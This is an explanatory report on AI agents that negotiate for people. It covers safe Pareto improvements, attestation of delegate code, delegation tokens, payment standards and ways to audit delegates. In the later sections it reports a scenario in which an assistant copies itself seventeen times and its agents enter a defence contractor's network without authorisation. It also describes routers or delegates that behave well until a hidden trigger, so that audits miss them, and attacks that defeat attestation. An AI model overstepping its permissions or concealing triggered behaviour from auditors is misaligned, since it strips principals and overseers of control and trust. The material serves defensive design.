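Instructions from people make the assumption harder to satisfy. Ada might tell her delegate to avoid a row with Ben. That gives the delegate a reason to swerve in the original game, but it may see no row to avoid in the token game, where it only names a word. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar objection based on Schelling's focal points, which are choices that stand out because of their labels or context. They reply that any context that affects play should count as part of the game, and would have to carry over into the new game along with the moves.

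Their argument that the two assumptions are consistent also suggests how to build a delegate that satisfies both. They imagine representatives who each own a book with one page for every possible structure of game. A representative removes the dominated moves, finds the page with the matching structure and plays the move it recommends. Renaming the moves or rescaling the payoffs doesn't change which page applies. A short program could similarly put every game into a standard form before passing it to a language model, and Ben could inspect that program. But the program needs numerical payoffs, so somebody would have to estimate how much Ada dislikes a row, which brings back the risk of getting that estimate wrong.

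Ben could also test Ada's delegate with the benchmark defined in *Same Game, Different Story* (2026). A tester presents one game under several descriptions that differ only in their labels, runs each description many times and records how often the model picks each move. Similar frequencies across descriptions would support the second assumption for that model and that kind of game.

### What Ben needs to know about the default

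When a clash does less harm, a player has less reason to avoid one. Ada might therefore give her delegate tougher instructions than she would without the SPI, much as an insured driver may take less care. If Ben suspects this, he may refuse the SPI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that Ben might insist on. The first is that Ada demands the same amount whether or not he takes part in the SPI. The second is that she demands what she would have demanded if she had known from the start that he wouldn't take part. Suppose Ada demands 60% of some shared income regardless of what Ben decides, but would have demanded only 50% if she had known from the start that he wouldn't take part. She meets the first condition but not the second. The group considers it an open question whether the second condition is necessary.

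Ada could prove that she meets the first condition by registering her delegate's instructions before Ben says whether he will take part. She has no similar way to prove that she meets the second, because registered instructions, though better than a hidden contract, can't show what she would have demanded in other circumstances.

Ben also has to confirm that Ada's delegate follows whatever new goals the SPI gives it. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this requires a very clear view of how the representative makes decisions. They think such a view seems unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own minds. A readable delegate therefore has an advantage over its principal in meeting this requirement.

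The same difficulty applies to surrogate goals, another type of SPI. An agent designs its successor to care about some new thing slightly more than about what the agent values, in the hope that anyone making threats will target the new thing. Suppose Ada's delegate cares as much about a worthless digital token as it does about her business. Someone who wants concessions can threaten the token instead, and Ada loses nothing if they carry out the threat. The delegate protects her by having a goal she doesn't share. Counterparts would have to see that the goal is real and that it hasn't made the delegate quicker to refuse.

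People could also rule out SPIs by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. Ada could have a similar effect if she irrevocably ordered her delegate to dare before she had heard of SPIs.

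### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) instead use programs that first work out what would happen by default and then replace that outcome if both sides can do better. The programs don't play a relabelled game, so this approach doesn't require the second assumption.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Ada and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots there is no meeting, and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way. A renegotiating program would instead follow these steps:

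1. Check whether the counterpart's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that result with the same improvement, play that improvement.
4. Otherwise, keep the default result.

Here the programs would detect that their defaults clash and could settle on the third slot, for a payoff of 1 each. But Ada would rather replace a clash with the first slot, and Ben would rather replace it with the second, so they could have the same dispute again over which improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side asks for, as long as it can't be safely improved further.

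DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem without requiring anyone to be so accommodating. Each program lists all the results it would accept, and its list can depend on the counterpart's program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best shared results. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, nobody expects to lose by listing enough results to guarantee both players a minimum. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the studio game without Concede, this is 1, the payoff for swerving against a delegate that dares. A clash would then leave Ada and Ben with at least 1 each instead of −9.

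The guarantee requires that the programs can read each other's code exactly, including how each would have responded to a different counterpart, and that the players submit them independently. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. This may be the hardest condition for people to meet, since Ben might well tell his delegate to push harder against anyone who seems ready to compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, wants to know how far the results depend on these assumptions. It also thinks the program with lists needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

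Renegotiation suits delegates better than people in one way. A computer can run Ada's delegate through a dispute that never took place and record what it chooses, but nobody can find out what Ada herself would have done. The delegate's choice is a true default only if it would choose the same way with no renegotiation to follow.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that don't require seeing how anyone makes decisions. They study promises that others can check by watching what the players do. Courts can enforce such promises, as can players' concern for their reputations.

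The simplest kind of safe Pareto improvement is a promise not to make certain moves. Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier paper has an example in which one player is always tempted to steal from a shared resource, so the other guards it, and they get payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first player commits to not stealing, the second no longer needs to guard it, and each gets 4. Only one side has to commit, so a person without a delegate could benefit from dealing with somebody who has one. In large games, however, a computer may take impractically long to work out which moves to give up.

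Token games are another option, and a computer can quickly find those that use lotteries. Ada and Ben don't need delegates to play one. They can write Dare or Swerve on pieces of paper, turn them over together and do what the agreement prescribes. Ben doesn't have to know how Ada decided, only see whether she keeps to the terms, and an escrow holding her payment could ensure that she does. A token game is therefore an SPI that two people can use without inspecting each other's minds, provided they would play it as they would have played the original game.

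Lotteries can weaken the guarantee. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. The token game replaces one default outcome, which gives them 5 and 0, with a two-thirds chance of 8 and −1 and a one-third chance of −1 and 8. This gives them 5 and 2 on average, but the first country ends up with −1 one time in three. A delegate that didn't know how much its principal dislikes risk could accept such a lottery against the principal's wishes. Both sides also need a way to hold the lottery that neither can rig, such as a public source of random numbers.

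A third kind of promise applies to players who can reveal what they would have done by default. They promise to replace each default outcome with a better one, so an SPI exists whenever some possible default outcome can be improved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the ability to reveal one's default a strong assumption. It might hold for someone who had publicly decided to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper, or for someone with a registered delegate.

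| Type of SPI | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New goals for the delegates | Each side can see that the other's delegate follows its new goals, and delegates play games of the same structure alike |
| Renegotiating programs | Exact reading of code, and no punishment for renegotiating |
| A promise to give up certain moves | Others can see which moves a player makes |
| A token game | Others can see whether players carry out the result, and players treat it like the original game |
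| A promise based on the default | Players can prove what they would have done |

### How often such improvements exist

In 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games to find out how common SPIs are. Each player had between three and nine moves, and every payoff was a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each method could produce an SPI.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players could gain |
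|---|---|---|
| New goals for the delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Token game in which players can also destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Without payments, no method offered a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) in much more than one game in ten. Payments made token games about five times as likely to offer one, but these SPIs depend most on how much each principal values money.

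The 46.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because in 33% of all games a token game with payments could benefit only one of the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken in which Ada's payoff for daring against a delegate that swerves is 6 instead of 5. The best SPI with payments raises her other payoffs and leaves all of Ben's unchanged. Ben gains nothing from it and could lose if his delegate has misjudged the value of the payments. He would be sensible to refuse unless Ada offered him something extra, which no SPI of this kind can include.

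Payments also gave the players more to argue about. When the players had different favourites among the token games with payments, a player who got the other's favourite gained only about 9% of the most they could have gained from any of them. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise, gave each about 62%. When the SPI gave the delegates new goals instead of using payments, the figures were 46% and 82%, and the players had different favourites in only 0.2% of games.

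Random games may not resemble real negotiations. Most disputes between people have a recognisable disaster that both sides want to avoid, such as a lawsuit or a strike, and random payoffs don't reproduce that pattern. The frequencies are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often Ada and Ben could use one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a method that works in almost any game where the total payoff can vary, including the studio game without Concede, for which no SPI with payments exists. Ada and Ben sell an investor a contract that pays 24 if both delegates dare and nothing otherwise. If both delegates dare, Ada and Ben both swerve instead of clashing, which is worth 3 to each. Each then pays the investor 12, which leaves each with −9, the same as if they had clashed. An investor who thinks each delegate will dare one time in six would pay up to 24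 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for the contract. Ada and Ben split the price, so each gains about 0.33 whatever happens.

The investor must have no influence over the delegates, and an escrow should keep the price secret until they have chosen, so that the price doesn't affect what they expect of each other. The debt is a larger difficulty for people, because Ada has to owe 12 in exchange for a gain of 0.33. The contract is safe for her only if paying 12 is no worse than losing her membership. If she would have to sell her car to raise the money, she might prefer the clash.

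## Who can verify the link between person and delegate

A registered delegate helps Ada only if Ben can tell, before he commits, that it acts for her. This is the last of the four premises behind sending a delegate. It combines several claims about the link between Ada and her delegate, and different people can check each one.

| Claim | Who can check it | How | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
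| The code Ben read is the code that is running | Ben, with the chip's maker vouching for the chip | A signed statement from the hardware | The chip maker, and anyone who can touch the machine |
| Ada authorised the delegate | Ben, with help from a company that knows who Ada is, or later a court | A credential that Ada signs | That company, and that nobody else has Ada's key |
| The delegate controls the money or moves at stake | Ben, through a bank, a registry or an escrow | Ada hands over the resources beforehand | Whoever holds them, and that Ada has kept no way to take them back |
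| The delegate reflects what Ada wants | Ada, in part, with an auditor's help | Rehearsals, compared with her own choices | Her judgement, and that the rehearsals resemble the real deal |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A thief could run the exact program Ben read, and Ada could authorise a delegate to sell a car she has already sold.

### Trust in the mechanism and trust in its surroundings

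Every check leaves Ben trusting both the checking mechanism and its surroundings, as with the safe that held the child's games console. Two cryptocurrency failures show the difference between the mechanism and its surroundings.

The DAO was an investment fund that started in 2016. Its rules were a program on Ethereum, a public record that many computers keep jointly. Attackers used a bug in the program to drain about $50 million. A mathematical proof that the program worked as intended might have prevented the theft.

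Terra's digital currency, UST, was meant to stay worth one dollar. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a companion currency, LUNA. In 2022 people lost confidence in both, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week. The programs had no bug, but the exchange could support UST only while people were willing to pay for LUNA, and inspecting the code could not guarantee that they would be.

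The DAO's investors eventually got their money back because the Ethereum community agreed to change its records. Ben might not find this reassuring, since enough people acting together could also reverse a payment he had fairly received.

The tools that check proofs can fail too. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in several of them and found seven ways to make the Rocq checker accept a proof of a false statement. Developers have since fixed the bugs. He found no such error in Lean's official checker. If a deal depends on a proof, Ben can have two independently written checkers check the proof.

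### Is the code that Ben read the code that is running?

Ada could show Ben an honest program and run a dishonest one on a computer he has never seen. Attestation is meant to prevent this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator can't normally read or alter. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain the technique. Applied to Ada's delegate, it would work like this:

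1. Ada publishes the delegate's source code. Ben, or someone he trusts, reads it, builds the program from it and calculates the program's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. Ada loads the program into the sealed area, and the hardware calculates the fingerprint of what she loaded.
3. Ben sends a fresh random number, so that Ada can't reply with an old statement.
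4. The hardware produces a statement containing the fingerprint, Ben's number and the encryption key for their connection. It signs the statement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. Ben's software checks the signature and the number, and compares the two fingerprints. If everything matches, it starts negotiating over that connection.

Including the encryption key stops Ada from getting a statement from an honest machine and then connecting Ben to a different one.

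A language model runs mostly on a graphics processor, so it needs a second statement from that processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the other party checks the statements from the main processor and the graphics processor together. The graphics processor releases the session keys only if the check succeeds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this protection slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and causes almost no slowdown for one with 70 billion.

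Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried attestation on AI agents for a developer who wants to keep an agent's design secret but prove that its answers pass through a published safety filter. The sealed area loads and measures the filter before it loads the private agent, so the signed statement covers only the filter. The researchers tampered with the filter's code, the statement or the agent's answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Generating and filtering answers took about 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much, but still only 19 cents an hour.

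In the car sale, Ada could likewise publish the rule for splitting the difference and keep her $6,000 minimum private. Ben could then confirm the rule without learning the minimum. But Ada's private part should contain only that number. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the sealed area might bypass the part that others have checked.

Ben also has to know that the fingerprint covers everything that affects the decision. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions and does not run the agent if any of them differs. It checks once, when a request arrives, which is enough for Ben only if nothing can change afterwards. If the program accepts new instructions during the negotiation, Ada can change what it does without changing its code, so Ben should check that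 the code stops accepting her instructions before the talks begin.

The statement doesn't cover outside services either. The agents Jin and colleagues tested sent their questions to a commercial language model, which users had to trust separately. Many agents reach such models through an intermediary called a router, which can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. Xie and colleagues moved the part of a router that handles messages into a sealed area and kept it to 851 lines of code, short enough to audit. When they planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. So Ben may not need to be a programmer to have a delegate's code checked, but he shouldn't rely on a single AI auditor.

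### Where attestation can fail

Attestation identifies a program without showing that the program is good. One of the filters that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content, but a valid attestation would still confirm that the filter had run. They say nobody should advertise an attestation as proof of safety.

Ben also has to trust the chip's maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, this means trusting that the company built no back door into the chip, keeps its signing keys secure, and left no exploitable flaw in the firmware, the chip's built-in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that, on an older generation of these chips, researchers used software alone to extract a secret that attestation depends on.

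A more serious problem for Ben is that Ada may own the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks costing under $1,000, and that Intel and AMD don't design their chips to resist such attacks. *πCreds* (2026) points out that anyone who extracts the signing key this way can sign false statements, which destroys the guarantee. An ordinary attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, so Ben can't tell whether it is in a guarded data centre or Ada's spare room. The delegates should therefore run somewhere that neither principal can reach, and Ben needs separate evidence that they do.

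Other methods don't need special hardware, but they have their own requirements. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) compares several:

- The company running the model can sign a receipt for its work, but then Ben is relying on the word of the party he wants to check.
- Ben can run the model again himself, but only if he has its weights, the full text it received and the random seed it used. Customers of a closed commercial model don't have these.
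- The company can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs. In the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* discusses, producing the proof takes each processor about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-processor system needs to read the prompt. Such proofs also apply to a simplified version of the model, so an honest company running the real one sometimes can't produce a valid proof.

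If a short program makes the final decision, rerunning it takes almost no time, but Ben would need every input, including the minimum price Ada wants to hide.

### Did Ada authorise it?

Even a perfect attestation would not connect the delegate to Ada. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, list what an outsider should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted specific actions. They propose building on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Ada's delegate would carry three signed digital records, called tokens:

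- a user token from the company that manages her account, with information about who she is
- an agent token that identifies the delegate and can describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token that Ada signs, which links the other two and sets out what the delegate may do and for how long

Ben's delegate would carry its own tokens, so the two delegates could check each other. Without these checks, a stranger could negotiate as Ada and disappear with Ben's money.

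The tokens show that somebody used Ada's account and key, but not that it was Ada. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that thieves can steal an agent's ID, and that IDs relying on certificates from outside companies inherit those companies' security problems. South and colleagues would allow the delegate to be linked to an email account or to a more robust digital identity. Ben might accept a link to an email account when the deal is for a bicycle, but not when it is for a house.

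Ada also has to state precisely what she permits. South and colleagues consider plain language too unreliable to enforce by itself, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest having a language model translate her wishes into exact rules, which she reviews and ordinary software then enforces. Asking her to approve every action would be less effective, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

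Payment companies are developing standards along these lines. Suppose Ada wants an agent to buy her a bicycle for up to $500 while she is asleep. Under Google's AP2 standard, as *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies it, the purchase would work like this:

1. The agent drafts her limits, and a consent screen displays them. No language model may operate this screen, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to change what she sees.
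2. Ada signs the limits. They include the agent's own digital key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds a bicycle, signs that particular purchase and sends it with her signed limits.
4. The shop's software checks that the goods are within her limits. The company that provides her payment details does the same for the payment.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which Ada can use as evidence in a dispute.

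Each company sees only the limits it needs for its own check. The payment company could therefore enforce a customer's $500 limit without revealing it to the shop, which might otherwise charge her the full $500.

AP2 forbids an agent from offering the same permission to a second shop until the first has rejected it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes another way to enforce a total spending limit. Suppose a delegate may spend $10,000 in total and two sellers each request $6,000 at the same moment. The proposed system sets aside $6,000 for one request before issuing a single-use permission to pay, so the other request fails because only $4,000 remains.

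AP2 standardises how people give permission, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of what they approved, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Google and Mastercard have contributed both to the alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group, according to PPC Land.

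Standards for identifying the agents themselves are less settled. Chan (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, have an identifier, and thought identifiers most justified for systems that make financial transactions or contact people. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the problem kept coming up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. She asks how identifying agents would affect the people they act for, whose privacy may suffer.

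### A real person without a name

Ben may only want to know that a real person stands behind the delegate. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a hypothetical online marketplace where people can prove this without revealing who they are, so that buyers and sellers can filter out AI assistants with nobody behind them. In March 2026, the identity company World released a version of this idea, a tool called AgentKit, as Jungco reports in *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions* (2026). A person verified by World can pass proof of personhood to an agent, which can then show that a unique human backs it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

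But Ben can't sue somebody he can't identify, as *Personhood credentials* acknowledges. Whether he needs Ada's name depends on what else protects him. He can manage without it if an escrow already holds the car's documents, but not if his only protection is a lawsuit.

### Permission that Ada or a platform can withdraw

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a person's right to use an AI agent in their online accounts as revocable, so the person must be able to end the agent's access. Ben can accept this if cancelling affects only future deals. He would then need to know whether Ada cancelled before or after the delegate agreed to his deal, so both events should go into a record that she can't backdate.

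The platform that hosts Ada's account can also interfere. A marketplace might block all automated use to prevent fraud or protect its own business, so Ada's delegate could agree on a price but be unable to log in to pay. Zhang and Xu suggest certifying agents that meet requirements such as clear authorisation and auditable records. A platform could still refuse uncertified agents, but couldn't refuse a certified one merely for being automated. Ben could check for a certificate before negotiating. Certification also requires revocability, but a revocation would have to leave finished deals in place.

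### Does the delegate control what is at stake?

The most direct way to show control is to transfer custody before the talks begin. Ada gives the money or documents to the delegate or an escrow, and Ben asks the holder to confirm that it has them. The deal can then go through without Ada's approval. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock works similarly, paying an agent once the agent proves it has reached the goal.

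*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this idea to an inventor looking for an investor. The inventor must reveal the invention before the investor will pay, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. In the paper's model, the inventor and investor each appoint an AI agent inside secure hardware, where tamper-proof programs control both disclosure and payment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that any deal the agents make binds their principals. Because the investor can't take the invention and leave, the inventor's best strategy is to let the agent disclose everything inside the secure hardware.

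The agents may still make mistakes, but in the model, capping what the investor's agent can spend and setting a minimum the inventor's agent can accept preserves most of the benefit. The model also allows for hardware that can protect an invention only up to a certain value. Above that value, the inventor should disclose only part of the idea, which is still better than disclosing nothing. Ben could reason the same way about attestation, accepting it for a used car but asking for more protection if Ada would gain millions by breaking the hardware.

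Custody reassures Ben only if it is exclusive. Giving a delegate the password to a bank account proves little if Ada remembers the password. For digital money, a program in the sealed area could create the account's key and never release it. Ben could then confirm from the code and the attestation that Ada has no copy. For the car, he would have to rely on the escrow and the vehicle registry. For anything Ada can't hand over, he still needs a bond.

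The link holds only if the code is authentic, the authorisation is real and the delegate controls the resources. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ben gains by cooperating only if he thinks the chance that the delegate controls Ada's move is more than one in three. If he considers each condition 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is barely enough. In the version where mutual cooperation is worth only 1.25 to him and he needs 80%, each condition would have to be about 93% likely. Near-perfect attestation of the code therefore does little for Ben if he suspects that Ada has kept a copy of the key.

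### What the law can add

A court might hold Ada to a deal even if her delegate controlled nothing, as long as the law treats the delegate's agreement as hers. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for countries to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under such a rule, Ada couldn't get out of the sale just because a program had agreed to it.

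Ben would still have to prove that the program was acting for Ada at the time. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary computer logs can't always show this. Suppose one assistant is selling Ada's car for her and old company cars for her employer. A log entry that shows the assistant accepting $7,000 from Ben may fit either job. The time of the entry doesn't show which job it belongs to, because the assistant may switch between jobs or pass part of one to another agent. Mishra and Sharad propose labeling every action, as it happens, with an identifier for the permission it was taken under, and tracking any permission that one agent passes to another. The record would show what the assistant did under Ada's permission, but not whether she intended it.

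*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story to illustrate how difficult attribution could become. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and some of them connect to a defence contractor's network without authorisation. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

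Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. If Ada used one to sell her car, the arrangement might look like this:

- Ada registers as the A-corp's owner, which is public information, and transfers the car to it.
- Her delegate receives the A-corp's secure digital certificate. The law treats an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.
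- The delegate can give other agents narrower permissions, such as arranging an inspection but not agreeing on a price.
- Ben's software checks the certificate and whether the action is within the permission. If it is, the A-corp can't escape the deal by claiming that one of its agents acted without authority.

The A-corp combines authorisation with custody, since it is traceable to Ada and owns the car. Ben would still need attestation or some other inspection to know in advance how the delegate would decide.

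Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so Ada would normally lose only what she had put into the A-corp. If the A-corp owed Ben $7,000 and had only $2,000, he might recover just $2,000. A court could make Ada pay the rest if, for example, she had given the A-corp too little money for its business or had used it to hide a fraud. Ben would be safer checking the A-corp's assets before he dealt with it. The delegate would also have to guard the certificate, because the A-corp would be responsible for the actions of any agent that received broad permissions and misused them.

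The A-corp is only a proposal. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough and that the law may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents. They point out that the necessary software is already common, since companies use similar keys and permissions to control access to email and bank transfers. The rest would require new legislation.

### Does the delegate reflect what Ada wants?

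Ben can't directly check whether Ada's delegate follows her wishes, because he would need to know those wishes as well as the delegate's behaviour. Ada is in a better position to check, but her satisfaction is weak evidence, since people in Project Deal hardly seemed to notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. She can learn more by testing the delegate before it has authority to bind her.

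One way for Ada to test her delegate is to write down how she would respond to 30 imaginary offers, including some awkward ones, such as a buyer who wants to pay next month. The delegate responds to the same offers without seeing her answers. If several of its answers differ from hers, she can correct its instructions and try again with new offers. If all 30 match, she has reason to be confident, but not certain, because a delegate that misjudged 10% of such offers would still have about a 4% chance of passing. To rule out an error rate of 1% with similar confidence, she would need to answer about 300 offers, which is more work than most people would do to sell a car.

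Rehearsals are better at finding honest misunderstandings than deliberate deception. Xie and colleagues note that a malicious router can behave well until it receives a particular keyword or a certain number of requests, so an auditor who tests a limited set of cases may find nothing wrong. A delegate with hidden instructions could pass a rehearsal in the same way.

Professional auditors can run far more tests by inventing the people being represented. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain for fictional people against a scripted counterpart. Each person has private facts that are easy to recognise, so the testers can detect a leak without asking another AI model to judge the conversation. Ada could learn from such an audit that a delegate generally keeps secrets and respects limits, but not whether it would understand why she prefers to sell to a neighbour.

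A second AI model could also review the delegate's decisions, but the two models' errors are likely to overlap. Both have only the information Ada gave them, and the research on digital twins found that models tend to fall back on their own default answers when they imitate a person. If each model missed 20% of mistakes and their errors were independent, both would miss only 4%, but overlapping errors would raise that figure. Agreement between the models may mean only that they rely on the same assumption. Their disagreements are more useful because they show Ada which questions she needs to answer herself. If one model would accept a late payment and the other wouldn't, she can settle the point before the talks begin.

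For questions that Ada can't answer until she faces a real offer, she can require the delegate to check with her before it agrees.

Attestation can protect Ada as well as Ben. The company that provides her delegate might change the model after she tests it. Jin and colleagues describe earlier research that used attestation to show users that the model they were talking to had passed a particular audit. Ada could confirm the same way that the delegate in the negotiation is the one she tested. If the model's fingerprint has changed, she should test it again before letting it make binding commitments for her.
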